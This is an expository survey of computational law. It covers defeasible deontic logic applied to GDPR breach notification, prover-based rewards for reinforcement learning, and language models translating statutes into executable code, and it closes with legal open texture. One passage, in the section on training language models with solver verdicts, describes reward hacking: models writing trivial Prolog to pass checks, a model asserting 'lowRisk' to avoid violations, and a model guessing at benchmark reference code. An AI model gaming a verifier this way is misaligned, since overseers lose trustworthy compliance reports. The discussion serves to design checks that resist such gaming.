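Defeasible deontic logic keeps violated duties and also handles exceptions. It represents norms as rules, and a defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, describe a version built from these parts:

| Part | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
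| Fact | a | The prover accepts a as true |
| Strict rule | a → b | Whenever a holds, b holds |
| Defeasible rule | a ⇒ b | If a holds, b follows unless a contrary rule prevents it |
| Defeater | a ⤳ b | If a holds, it can block the conclusion ¬b, but it can't establish b |
| Superiority relation | r₂ > r₁ | If the two rules conflict, r₂ prevails |

The subscript on a rule's arrow shows what kind of conclusion the rule gives. If a holds, a ⇒O b creates a duty to do b, and a ⇒P b creates a permission to do b. A prohibition, F b, is a duty not to do b. Governatori and colleagues illustrate defeaters with a ban on private cars on weekends with heavy air pollution. In an emergency, a defeater lifts the ban without obliging anyone to drive.

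*Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) gives an example of ranked rules from a sales contract. Special orders get no discount, premium customers get one, and goods in a promotion don't. Each rule overrides the one before it, so a premium customer who places a special order gets the discount, but not if the goods are in a promotion.

To prove a duty to do q, the prover goes through three steps:

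1. It looks for an applicable rule that creates the duty. A rule is applicable if every plain condition in it is a fact and the prover has already proved every duty or permission in its conditions.
2. It collects all the rules for the opposite conclusion, ¬q.
3. It discards those that aren't applicable. For each one left, it needs a stronger applicable rule in favour of q.

If the prover can prove q as an obligation, it marks the result +∂O q. If it can show that no such proof is possible, it marks −∂O q. The corresponding marks for permissions are +∂P and −∂P. Computing these results takes time proportional to the size of the rule set.

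Chisholm's example no longer produces a contradiction. Suppose the rules are ⇒O go, go ⇒O tell, and ¬go ⇒O ¬tell, and the only fact is ¬go. The first rule gives a duty to go, which Jones has violated. The second doesn't apply, because it requires the fact that he goes, not just a duty to go. The third gives a duty not to tell the neighbours he is coming. The two duties are compatible, and the prover can report both.

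Standard deontic logic treats a permission as only the absence of a prohibition, which Governatori and colleagues call a weak permission. A strong permission is one that the text states, usually as an exception to a duty. This distinction helps when tracing a decision, because a strong permission comes from a specific provision, while a weak one may only mean that nobody encoded a ban.

However, a missing ranking can hide a conflict between rules. In another of their examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has ranked the rules, the prover derives neither duty, so an ambulance violates nothing whether it drives in or stays outside. A Catala program would stop with a conflict error in the same situation, which is safer if the encoder forgot the ranking.

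### Article 33(1), worked in full

As adopted in 2016, Article 33(1) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to notify the supervisory authority of a data breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The duty doesn't apply if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A notification made after 72 hours must come with reasons for the delay. Four rules cover most of this:

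```
r1: breach               ⇒O  notify
r2: breach, lowRisk      ⇒P  ¬notify
r3: O notify, feasible   ⇒O  in72
r4: O notify, ¬in72      ⇒O  reasons

r2 > r1
```

"in72" means that the controller notified the authority within 72 hours, and "feasible" means that it could have done so. Rules r3 and r4 apply only if there is a duty to notify, so the exception in r2 removes all three duties. The encoding omits "without undue delay", so a controller that finished its report on the first day and sent it at hour 71 would pass, although a regulator might object.

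Suppose a clinic discovers that a laptop containing patient records has been stolen, and ten days later an auditor checks how the clinic responded. In the first case, strong encryption makes the records unreadable, so the auditor accepts that a risk is unlikely, and the clinic has told nobody. In the second, the records were readable, and the clinic notified the authority 90 hours after discovering the theft, with reasons for the delay. The third case is the same as the second, except that the clinic gave no reasons. The clinic could have met the deadline in all three cases.

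| | Encrypted, no notice | Late notice with reasons | Late notice without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | breach, feasible, lowRisk, ¬notify, ¬in72, ¬reasons | breach, feasible, notify, ¬in72, reasons | breach, feasible, notify, ¬in72, ¬reasons |
| r1 | Applicable, but r2 blocks it: −∂O notify | No applicable rule opposes it: +∂O notify | No applicable rule opposes it: +∂O notify |
| r2 | Applicable and stronger than r1: +∂P ¬notify | Discarded, since lowRisk is not a fact | Discarded, since lowRisk is not a fact |
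| r3 | Discarded, since there is no duty to notify: −∂O in72 | +∂O in72 | +∂O in72 |
| r4 | Discarded for the same reason: −∂O reasons | +∂O reasons | +∂O reasons |
| Verdict | No violation | Missed the deadline | Missed the deadline and gave no reasons |

The checker reaches each verdict by comparing the duties it has proved with the facts. In the second case, it has proved duties to notify, to do so within 72 hours and to give reasons. The clinic notified and gave reasons but violated the 72-hour deadline.

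Anyone who disputes a verdict can change a fact and run the rules again. If the regulator decides the encryption was weak, the auditor removes lowRisk from the first case. The prover then derives all three duties, and the clinic has violated them all. In the second case, if the clinic's systems were down for four days, the auditor removes "feasible". The clinic then has no duty to meet the deadline, so there is no violation, but r4 still requires the reasons.

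A dataset with only two labels, like the one behind Compliance Reasoner, loses most of these distinctions. The encrypted laptop would be labeled "permitted", and so would an unencrypted one that the clinic reported on the first day, although only the encrypted laptop relies on an exception. Both late notices would be labeled "prohibited", so training on those labels doesn't teach a model that a late notice with reasons is better than one without. This matters most to a clinic that asks for advice at hour 80, when it has missed the deadline and every remaining option has the same label.

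Even with a prover, whether someone has complied depends on how the encoder wrote the rules. Governatori and colleagues use the operator ⊗ for chains of duties. The rule x ⇒O a ⊗ b means that if x holds, a is obligatory, and if the person violates that duty, b becomes obligatory. In one of their examples, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that, pay 5% interest, and failing that, 10%. If the encoder wrote three separate rules, a customer who ends up paying the 10% has violated two of them. If the encoder wrote a single chain, the same customer has complied, though to a lower degree than by paying on time.

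This suits a contract that sets a price for lateness better than it suits a prohibition. Governatori and colleagues also use a chain for an Australian law against offering credit without a licence, with the civil penalty as the second link. On their definition, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied. For Article 33(1), a chain from in72 to reasons would similarly make the second clinic compliant. But the GDPR allows fines for infringing Article 33 and doesn't state that giving reasons excuses a late notice that could have been on time, so reading the article as separate rules seems better.

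### From the legal text to the prover

LegalRuleML, a format developed by the standards body OASIS, stores encoded rules together with information about their legal source. Lam and Hashmi describe its three components. The metadata records each norm's source, dates and jurisdiction, and the authority behind it. The statements hold the rules. The context links the two, because the same rule can be read differently in different places and periods. For r4, a LegalRuleML file could point to the second sentence of Article 33(1) and to the version in force at the time of the theft.

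A LegalRuleML file can't be run directly, so Lam and Hashmi worked out how to translate it into a version of defeasible deontic logic that a reasoning engine can process. One such engine, the open-source theorem prover SPINdle, takes facts, rules and rankings and returns conclusions with their ∂ marks. Because each rule has its own label, an auditor can trace a conclusion to the rules that support it, then use the file to find the provision each rule came from.

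Checkers for business processes apply the same kind of reasoning to a whole workflow. An analyst records which facts each task makes true, such as "authority notified". The checker goes through the possible orders of tasks and determines which duties are in force after each task and whether a later task fulfils them. Before any customer data leaks, a company can use this to find a sequence of tasks that would lead to a late notice.

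The checker needs facts stated in the vocabulary of the rules, which real records rarely use. The clinic has emails and timestamps, so a program has to compute in72 from the timestamps, and a person has to decide whether the theft counts as lowRisk. As with Catala's log, the proof can't show whether that decision was right.

Writing the rules is also slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports from large projects that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. At that rate, one person would need about a month to encode the GDPR, which takes up 88 pages of the EU's Official Journal, including its long preamble. Partly for this reason, researchers now try to have language models write the rules.

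### A prover as the source of reward

Once the rules exist, developers can use a prover's verdicts as a training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the prover SPINdle this way to train a program to play a small version of Pac-Man. The player earns points for eating food pellets and can earn 200 more by eating a ghost. Neufeld's norms required the player to be "benevolent" and stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. SPINdle derived the ban on eating blue ghosts from these norms, so Neufeld did not have to list the forbidden moves.

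For each move a in game state s, Neufeld's system converted the state into facts and asked SPINdle whether the norms N forbade the move. The penalty was

R(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives +∂O ¬a from s and N, and 0 otherwise.

The program learned separate estimates of its future score and its future penalties, and used both to choose moves. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which strategies are best at avoiding violations. Doubling the penalty doubles every strategy's expected total penalty, so their ranking stays the same.

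Neufeld trained each program for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. In some tests, the prover also removed forbidden moves during play. Two ways of combining the score with the penalties gave identical results, so the table shows them together.

| Trained on | Prover removes forbidden moves | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
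| Score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training with penalties eliminated about five-sixths of the violations, but the program still ate roughly one ghost every seven games. Removing forbidden moves stopped the violations but ruined the program's play when it had never learned to plan around the ban. Combining the two methods worked best, and the program ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, in an accidental collision. The same combination makes sense for language models wherever a checker can run before an action takes effect.

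When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the trained program went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, the permission at first had no effect. The program's description of the game included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour, so the program couldn't learn to treat the two ghosts differently. Another version, which always put avoiding penalties first, stayed at its starting point, where it couldn't violate any rules.

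Neufeld's method also failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the program ought to do a and, if it doesn't, ought to do b, and its only other option is c. Because it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to do a forbids both b and c, so both get −1. The late clinic would have the same problem as with two labels, since a notice with reasons would get the same penalty as one without.

Three years later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, gave each norm its own penalty. The late clinic would then pay one penalty if it gave reasons and two if it didn't. They no longer used a deontic prover. Instead, they described each violation in temporal logic, which can express the deadline directly:

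◇(aware ∧ (¬notify U hour72))

This means that at some point the controller is aware of the breach and then doesn't notify before hour 72. Separate penalties also let a developer switch off one norm by setting its weight to zero. But the method trains programs that choose from a short list of moves, whereas a language model can write almost anything.

### Language models trained on a solver's verdicts

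*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) ran a similar experiment with language models. It generated small artificial sets of facts, rules and rankings, and used a purpose-built solver to produce both the training targets and the scores. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, but anyone on an emergency rescue may, and the second rule takes priority. For an apprentice on a rescue, the solver returns "permitted", along with the rule that decided the case and the rule it overrode.

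Zhang fine-tuned small models on different parts of this output. The last column in the table measures whether a model could reject a wrong answer or a faulty proof and identify the error.

| Training targets | Correct verdict | Correct proof | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Verdicts and proofs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verdicts, proofs and rejections | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

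A model trained only on verdicts got every verdict right but almost never gave the right proof. Some of the gap may be because the models didn't know the required format well, although the prompts described it and the models filled in some fields correctly. In any case, perfect verdicts did not show that a model could identify the deciding rule. A developer who wants traceable answers has to train for them and test them separately from verdicts.

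Zhang then used RL to train models to describe what changes when someone edits a rule set. Removing the ranking in the archive example leaves an unresolved conflict, removing the emergency makes entry forbidden, and adding an irrelevant fact changes nothing. One reward gave credit only for a fully correct description of the change. Another depended only on whether the model correctly described the change in the verdict, and a third gave partial credit for each correct part of the description.

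With the all-or-nothing reward, every answer in 44% of GRPO's groups got the same score, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Partial credit cut the share of such groups to 11%. Rewarding only the verdict made the model too ready to claim that something had changed. With that reward, a four-billion-parameter model could tell real changes from irrelevant ones in 70% of cases, compared with 79% for the all-or-nothing reward and 78% for partial credit. It gave complete descriptions in 43% to 44% of cases with all three rewards. On unfamiliar kinds of rule set, a smaller model named the right type of change 26% of the time, about as often as guessing among four options would.

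The solver's possible answers include permitted, forbidden, obligatory and "unresolved conflict", but none that Zhang describes records a violation, so this data has no counterpart to the late clinic. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald propose a proof checker for legal training and would add obligation, permission and prohibition to Catala, but they published the design without benchmarking it.

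They also argue that a model can't game a sound verifier, because the verifier never rewards an output it can't certify. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) gives reason for doubt. In its experiments with Prolog, a logic programming language, models rewarded mainly for code that ran and gave the right answer worked out the answer in ordinary language, then wrote a minimal program to output it. The programs ran correctly but contained little of the reasoning. Richer rewards produced more reasoning in Prolog, though the extra requirements on the code created more opportunities for error.

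Having lawyers write the rules in advance would prevent this shortcut, but the model could still influence the facts. If a model fills in the clinic's facts and is rewarded whenever the prover finds no violation, the easiest strategy is to assert lowRisk every time, which removes all three duties. Neufeld's program could not do this because its facts came directly from the game. For Article 33, the facts would have to come from timestamps, records and a person's assessment of the risk, none of which the model under training should be able to edit.

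## Language models that write the formal rules

The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. At the rate that Horner and colleagues cite, one person would need three to four years to encode it, and Parliament would keep amending it while they worked. A language model can draft the same encoding in minutes. People then review the draft, and an ordinary program or a solver applies it to cases.

A model that writes formal rules can also learn from legal text. Its training target is the code that people wrote for a provision, whereas Compliance Reasoner's is a verdict with reasoning. The trained model produces a program that lawyers can read and programmers can test before anyone relies on it.

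Errors can enter at each stage, as these examples from section 121 show:

| Stage | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the text | A provision is missing | Nobody supplies (c), so the job mover gets no exclusion |
| Declaring the inputs | A variable is missing or invented | The program has no input for the reason behind a sale |
| Writing the rules | Wrong structure or a missing exception | The $500,000 cap requires both spouses to have owned the home, though one is enough |
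| Extracting the facts | A wrong fact from the case | "Sold another home 18 months ago" becomes 18 months of ownership |
| Running the program | None of its own | It repeats the earlier errors for everyone they affect |

A compiler rejects code that uses a variable nobody declared. None of the examples in the table would stop a program from compiling.

### Collecting the rules

The text to translate may be hard to collect. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments that Georgetown University researchers ran in 2024 and early 2025 on SNAP and Medicaid, the American programmes that provide food assistance and health coverage to people on low incomes. Federal and state bodies both make the rules for these programmes, and often publish them in long PDFs scattered across websites.

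The researchers asked chatbots who was eligible. They also had GPT-4o summarise official policy documents, extract rules in machine-readable form, and write eligibility code. Two people who were not experts in the states' policies scored the chatbot answers and the summaries. The researchers compared the extracted rules with values they had verified by hand, and judged the code qualitatively.

When asked for all the eligibility criteria at once, the chatbots averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but 2.0 for completeness. Asking about one criterion at a time raised completeness to 3.1. The models are now old, but the result shows why fluent answers can mislead a reviewer, because a missing criterion is harder to notice than a wrong one. The researchers concluded that models could help write code, but complex rules still needed outside documents and human oversight.

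### Statutes paired with code

Catala's developers have published enough code to train on. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) uses a dataset of 591 French provisions on housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. Each provision comes with the Catala code that programmers and lawyers wrote for it and the declarations of the variables that the code uses. The researchers used 416 provisions for SFT and 89 for testing. They also tried GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, giving it similar provisions and their code as examples in the prompt.

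| Model | Valid syntax | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1, one example | 46.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1, 16 examples | 88.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 61.2% |

CodeBLEU measures how closely the generated code resembles the human version in words, syntax and how values pass between variables. GPT-4.1 had probably seen almost no Catala, so the effect of a few examples is impressive. The best fine-tuned model wrote valid code for 83 of the 89 provisions and GPT-4.1 for 79, a difference within the margin of error.

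Neither measure shows whether the code gives the right amount. In one sample, the human version applies a figure of €8,181 from January to September 2023, while the fine-tuned model's version applies it until the end of December. The two look almost the same, but they differ for every claim in the last three months of the year. Conversely, a model lost marks for writing "up to 30 April" where the human version had the equivalent "before 1 May".

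Some provisions don't contain the dates that the code needs, so the model invents them. In one sample, the model left out an exception beginning "sauf s'il s'agit" ("except in the case of") and added a date condition that was not in the text. A compiler would have rejected this code because it was also ungrammatical, but would have accepted grammatical code with the same omission.

The benchmark also doesn't test declaring the variables, which is some of the hardest work and which people had already done. Lorenzo and colleagues had some unit tests, which run code on set inputs and check the results, but did not use them because the tests covered whole programs. They say that nobody should use the generated code as it stands, and suggest it as a first draft for a lawyer and a programmer to work on together. *Closing the Loop* cites the 88.8% to support translating law automatically for its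 proof checker, although that figure measures only valid syntax.

### Having experts check the rules

Horner and colleagues checked meaning as well as form. They had models translate complaint-handling rules from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into defeasible deontic logic. For each short piece of text, reviewers asked whether the rules covered everything in it. They then asked whether each rule

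- was valid in form,
- had the right meaning,
- used the right kind of norm,
- had suitable conditions, and
- used clear names, repeating earlier ones where appropriate.

The score for a piece of text is

S = m × (average share of these five checks that each rule passes),

where m is 1 if the rules cover the whole text and 0.5 if they don't. A rule that fails one check automatically fails the later ones.

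The check on coverage matters because a set of rules can be incomplete even when each rule is correct. Under the code, a phone company may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. One draft had four rules permitting closure in those situations, but none forbidding it in other situations. A prover using that draft would never report a complaint that the company closed improperly.

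Models also used names inconsistently. For example, they created a condition for compliance with clause 8.2.1(c) but did not use it when they translated that clause, so the prover would have no way to establish the condition. Giving the models a list of names they had already used made them reuse more names, but often in the wrong places.

The researchers also compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same text:

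| Model | Rules written | Rules matching an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, all the text at once | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other pieces of text | 45 | 36 |

One pass of fine-tuning on so few examples improved the results, but further passes made them worse. Even the best models missed 16 of the experts' rules. But every rule had the right kind of norm, so the models rarely confused "may" with "must" once the prompt was good enough.

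Matching the experts is an imperfect test of accuracy. The code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment. The experts left this requirement out, so models that included it lost marks. Horner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

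Reviewers can also overlook mistakes. The prompt used by Horner and colleagues includes an example rule that bans disclosing personal information, except as required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman or with the customer's consent. The sample answer turns the ombudsman exception into a duty to disclose, although the text seems only to lift the ban. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small test in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT was asked to translate four statements. Its author didn't notice three failures until writing the paper. The model also called functions that did not exist, but that error shows up as soon as someone runs the code.

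### Separating the rules from the facts

Running the code on cases with known answers tests it directly. SARA, a dataset for testing statutory reasoning, contains invented cases and nine sections of American tax law, edited to remove ambiguity. People translated all of it into Prolog, so the correct answers are known. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used the 100 cases where the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes.

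The study compared three methods. In the first, the model calculated the tax itself. In the second, it wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts. In the third, it translated only the facts into Prolog and used rules that people had written. A program that failed or ran for more than ten seconds counted as no answer.

| Model | Calculates directly: right / wrong | Writes rules and facts: right / wrong / no answer | Writes facts only: right / wrong / no answer |
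|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Having the model write the whole program helped o3 but reduced the number of right answers from the other two. It also reduced wrong answers from all three models, because many bad programs failed to run and so gave no answer. No answer is safer for a taxpayer than a wrong one, which they might file without asking an accountant.

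Jurayj and colleagues measure this difference in dollars. An overpayment costs its full amount, a large underpayment costs a 20% penalty, and no answer costs $270, the average cost of filing a return. By this measure, GPT-5's average cost per case fell from $299 to $123 when it wrote Prolog, even though it got fewer cases right. The measure is lenient toward underpayments of up to $5,000, which cost nothing.

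All three models did best with rules that people had written. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts with those rules also included five similar cases and their translations. When the researchers chose the five cases at random, GPT-4.1 got 71 cases right instead of 87. Still, the result supports writing and reviewing the rules once. If a model writes a new program for every taxpayer, nobody can check the rules in advance, and two people with the same facts may get different rules.

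The remaining errors came mostly from the facts. Every method failed on two cases in which an employer hired overlapping groups of people for different parts of the year. One safeguard is to translate the facts twice and accept an answer only if both programs agree. With this safeguard, GPT-4.1 got 81 cases right and 5 wrong, and left 14 unanswered.

*Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a similar division of work for Dutch insolvency law. People write the Catala program by hand, and a language model supplies its inputs, using earlier judgments to help with terms that the law leaves open.

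### Tests on working government rules

SARA's statutes are tidier than real ones. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used 95 decision models from a Dutch government website where people check whether they need a permit to build or to do something that affects the environment. Each decision model is a set of linked tables. GPT-5.1, with reasoning turned off, had to write the tables from the legal text and one example. In some runs, it also received a list of the inputs and outputs.

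For 58 of the decision models, Graus could run the official and generated versions on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. In the two settings where the prompt listed the inputs and outputs, the generated versions gave the official answer on an average of 51% and 53% of each model's combinations. In the better setting, at least one of five drafts matched the official version completely for 19 of the 58 models, but a developer without the official version wouldn't know which draft to pick.

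These averages are weaker than they look. The generated versions averaged about 60% on the 34 of 58 decision models that give a yes-or-no answer, but always giving a model's more common answer would match at least half its combinations. Rare combinations also count as much as common ones, so the score could be quite different for the applications people really make.

Graus also measured how similar the generated tables were in structure to the official ones. For a decision model about wind turbine noise, the similarity was 0.85 out of 1, but only 30% of the answers matched. For one about alarm systems, the similarity was 0.37, but every answer matched because the steps the language model had left out had no effect. The measure compares how inputs, decisions and outputs connect, but not the rules inside each decision, so a program can score high even when its rules misstate the law.

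### When there is no official version

Most statutes have no official program to compare a model's version with. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* has nine language models separately formalise ten EU provisions. Each model writes each provision as a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. Another model matches the concepts in different trees, and a solver searches for combinations of facts on which two trees give different results. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common for a useful comparison, about half gave different results on at least one case.

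Some of these disagreements reflect uncertainty about what the law means. In one scenario, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' trees classified it as prohibited under Article 5 of the AI Act and four did not. The trees differed on whether the words about law enforcement are a separate exception, which legal commentators also dispute. A reviewer who saw only one tree might not have noticed that the text could be read another way.

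Other disagreements come from mistakes. EU law on unfair contract terms gives special treatment to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for this when either one was enough, and comparison with the other models exposed the error. But Kimi and GLM-5.1 shared a different mistake about the same test, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

*Time as Structure* (2026) warns of the same limitation. A model extracted dates and deadlines from legal documents, then translated the extracted rules into Catala so that the program could recalculate the dates. Of 45 programs, 40 compiled and ran. But if the model misread a date in the document, the extraction and the program could agree on the same wrong date. Only 19 of the documents produced any value that both described, so there was often nothing to compare.

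Records from practice can provide a more independent test. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, asked four recent models to write Python functions that determine whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Bae compared the functions' results with 10,901 annual reports in which listed companies stated their own status, and with the results of a program Bae had written from the law.

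| Program | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given no law | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the right provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Bae's own program | – | 89.1% |

Gemini's code agrees almost perfectly with Bae's program but disagrees with the reports about one time in nine. Giving the model the law also improves agreement with the reports only about half as much as it improves agreement with Bae's program. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since code that copies Bae's program faithfully also copies its mistakes. The reports may be wrong too, because companies can misjudge their own status. Many of the mismatches probably arise because Bae's program leaves out tests of whether a company is independent of a larger group.

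Code can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. One function from Bae's experiment omitted a provision that temporarily protected companies from new size limits. It still gave the right answers through 2017 because it applied a different provision, a three-year grace period. The function would have passed a test that used only cases from those years, although the two provisions could give different answers from 2018 on.

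Whoever reviews generated rules should keep some test cases where the model can't reach them. Bae threw out the first round of results because names of evaluation files had appeared in 33 of 78 logs. Without having been given the law, the model named the correct revenue limit every time in that round, compared with 60% of the time once Bae isolated it from the project's files. Even after that, one response contained guesses about the benchmark author's reference code.

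### Formal structure without a solver

Some systems give the law a formal structure but leave the verdict to a trained model. *GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split a regulation into units, each recording who must do what, under what conditions, and where the requirement applies. The units form a graph, with links that preserve cross-references and exceptions. A second graph represents the people and events in the case, along with their legal roles. For example, it marks a company that handles data on another's behalf as a "processor", the GDPR's term.

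A trained network then scores how well each relevant unit fits the case. This prevents a provision from appearing without the exception beside it, and a reader can see which provisions the network considered. But the verdict is still a learned score, so there is no proof to check.

The reported results also provide little evidence about compliance, because none of the tasks involved judging whether someone's conduct broke a rule. GraphCompliance was tested on matching EU directives with British legislation, finding required disclosures in privacy policies, and detecting conflicts between contract terms. Its correlations with the correct labels on the three datasets were 0.802, 0.682 and 0.793, where 1 would be perfect.

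*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) uses code to make the decision. Its template separates whether a regulation applies, whether the conduct complies, and what legal effect follows. One component writes the code and another checks it, and they repeat this until a draft passes. The system then runs the code on the evidence in a case. The automatic check saves reviewers' time, but the checker may misread the text in the same way as the writer, as happened with Kimi and GLM-5.1.

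A company could use this arrangement to control its customer-service assistant. A model would translate the refund policy into code, the manager responsible for the policy would test the code, and the code would check each refund before the assistant issued it. The purchase date and membership status should come from the company's database, because a customer can misstate both in conversation. Checking what the assistant writes is harder, because another model has to recognise a sentence like "we'll make an exception this once" as a promise of a refund before the code can compare it with the policy.

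## Terms whose meaning the text leaves open

A shop can look up when a customer bought something and whether the customer is a member. But if its refund policy also allows late refunds in "exceptional cases", it can't look up whether a case is exceptional, because nobody has decided in advance which cases are. Statutes contain many terms like this. Someone has to decide whether each term covers the case at hand, and the choice of method affects who decides and whether others can find and dispute the decision.

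### Cats, gold and vehicles

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. As Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither past usage nor the facts determine whether the term applies. People define a concept for the kinds of cases they have thought about and leave other cases open. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether such an animal would still be a cat. He made the same point with a hypothetical metal that passes every test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

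Waismann held that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can write a rule for a case that nobody has imagined. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of whether a man of 180 cm is tall. The question has no definite answer, but anyone who needs one can set a cutoff. Treasury did something similar with its 50-mile safe harbour for sellers who change jobs. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* notes that Waismann contrasted empirical concepts with mathematical ones, which are closed. The fraction in the job mover's cap is mathematical, so it causes no trouble once someone has settled its inputs.

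An ambiguous word or phrase has two or more separate readings, and choosing one resolves the ambiguity for everyone. For example, the "2 years" in section 121(b)(3) could mean 730 days or two calendar years, and an official could specify which in one sentence.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought open texture into law. In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart thought it debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Hart's penumbra is wider than Waismann's open texture because it includes much ordinary vagueness, such as whether a familiar object like a bicycle counts as a vehicle. Lawyers generally use "open texture" in Hart's wider sense.

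Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on the purpose of the rule. In his example, some residents want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller objected to the idea that language alone fixes a core and did not really dispute the penumbra.

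Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. An annotator who applies the word "sleep" literally would label the passenger an offender and the other man innocent, probably without noticing any difficulty. Searching a statute for doubtful words will miss cases like these, because the difficulty comes from the law's purpose rather than the meaning of "sleep".

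### Why legislators leave terms open

Legislators often choose open wording deliberately. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. A statute with several possible meanings is easier to pass because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. Open wording also adapts to circumstances the drafters could not predict. Hart counted this as an advantage, according to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991). However, open wording makes the law harder for officials and courts to interpret and enforce.

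Several institutions then narrow the term. Agencies issue regulations and guidance, legislatures amend statutes that cause trouble, and courts decide disputes. American courts follow earlier rulings under *stare decisis*, so each decision removes some of the doubt for later cases. Judges also use canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. One canon is that a list of specific things implicitly excludes anything not on it. A court can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone's conduct.

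### Two open terms in section 121

Congress left it to Treasury to define "unforeseen circumstances". Treasury's first definition covered any event that the seller did not anticipate before buying and moving into the home. A commentator objected that this would let almost any sale qualify, and in the final version Treasury changed "did not anticipate" to "could not reasonably have anticipated" (Federal Register, 2004). A seller who never thought about traffic noise before buying could have passed the old test but would fail the new one if the road was already busy. The new definition is narrower, but it still depends on an open word, "reasonably".

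The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later had to apply that word. TheTaxBook's *Reduced Home Sale Exclusion* summarises the case of a couple with one child who bought a two-bedroom condominium, then sold it to move somewhere larger after having a second child. One factor in the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201628002* (2016) is whether the home's suitability as a residence has materially changed. The IRS decided that it had, and that the couple had sold because of unforeseen circumstances.

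Many people would say that a couple with one child could reasonably have anticipated another. Treasury's list of events that qualify automatically, in the eCFR, includes multiple births from a single pregnancy but not the birth of one child, so the canon about lists would count against this couple. But the canon is not decisive, because sellers can also qualify under the general test. Before the ruling, a careful annotator could have defended either label. The ruling did not fully settle the question, because other taxpayers cannot cite a letter ruling as precedent.

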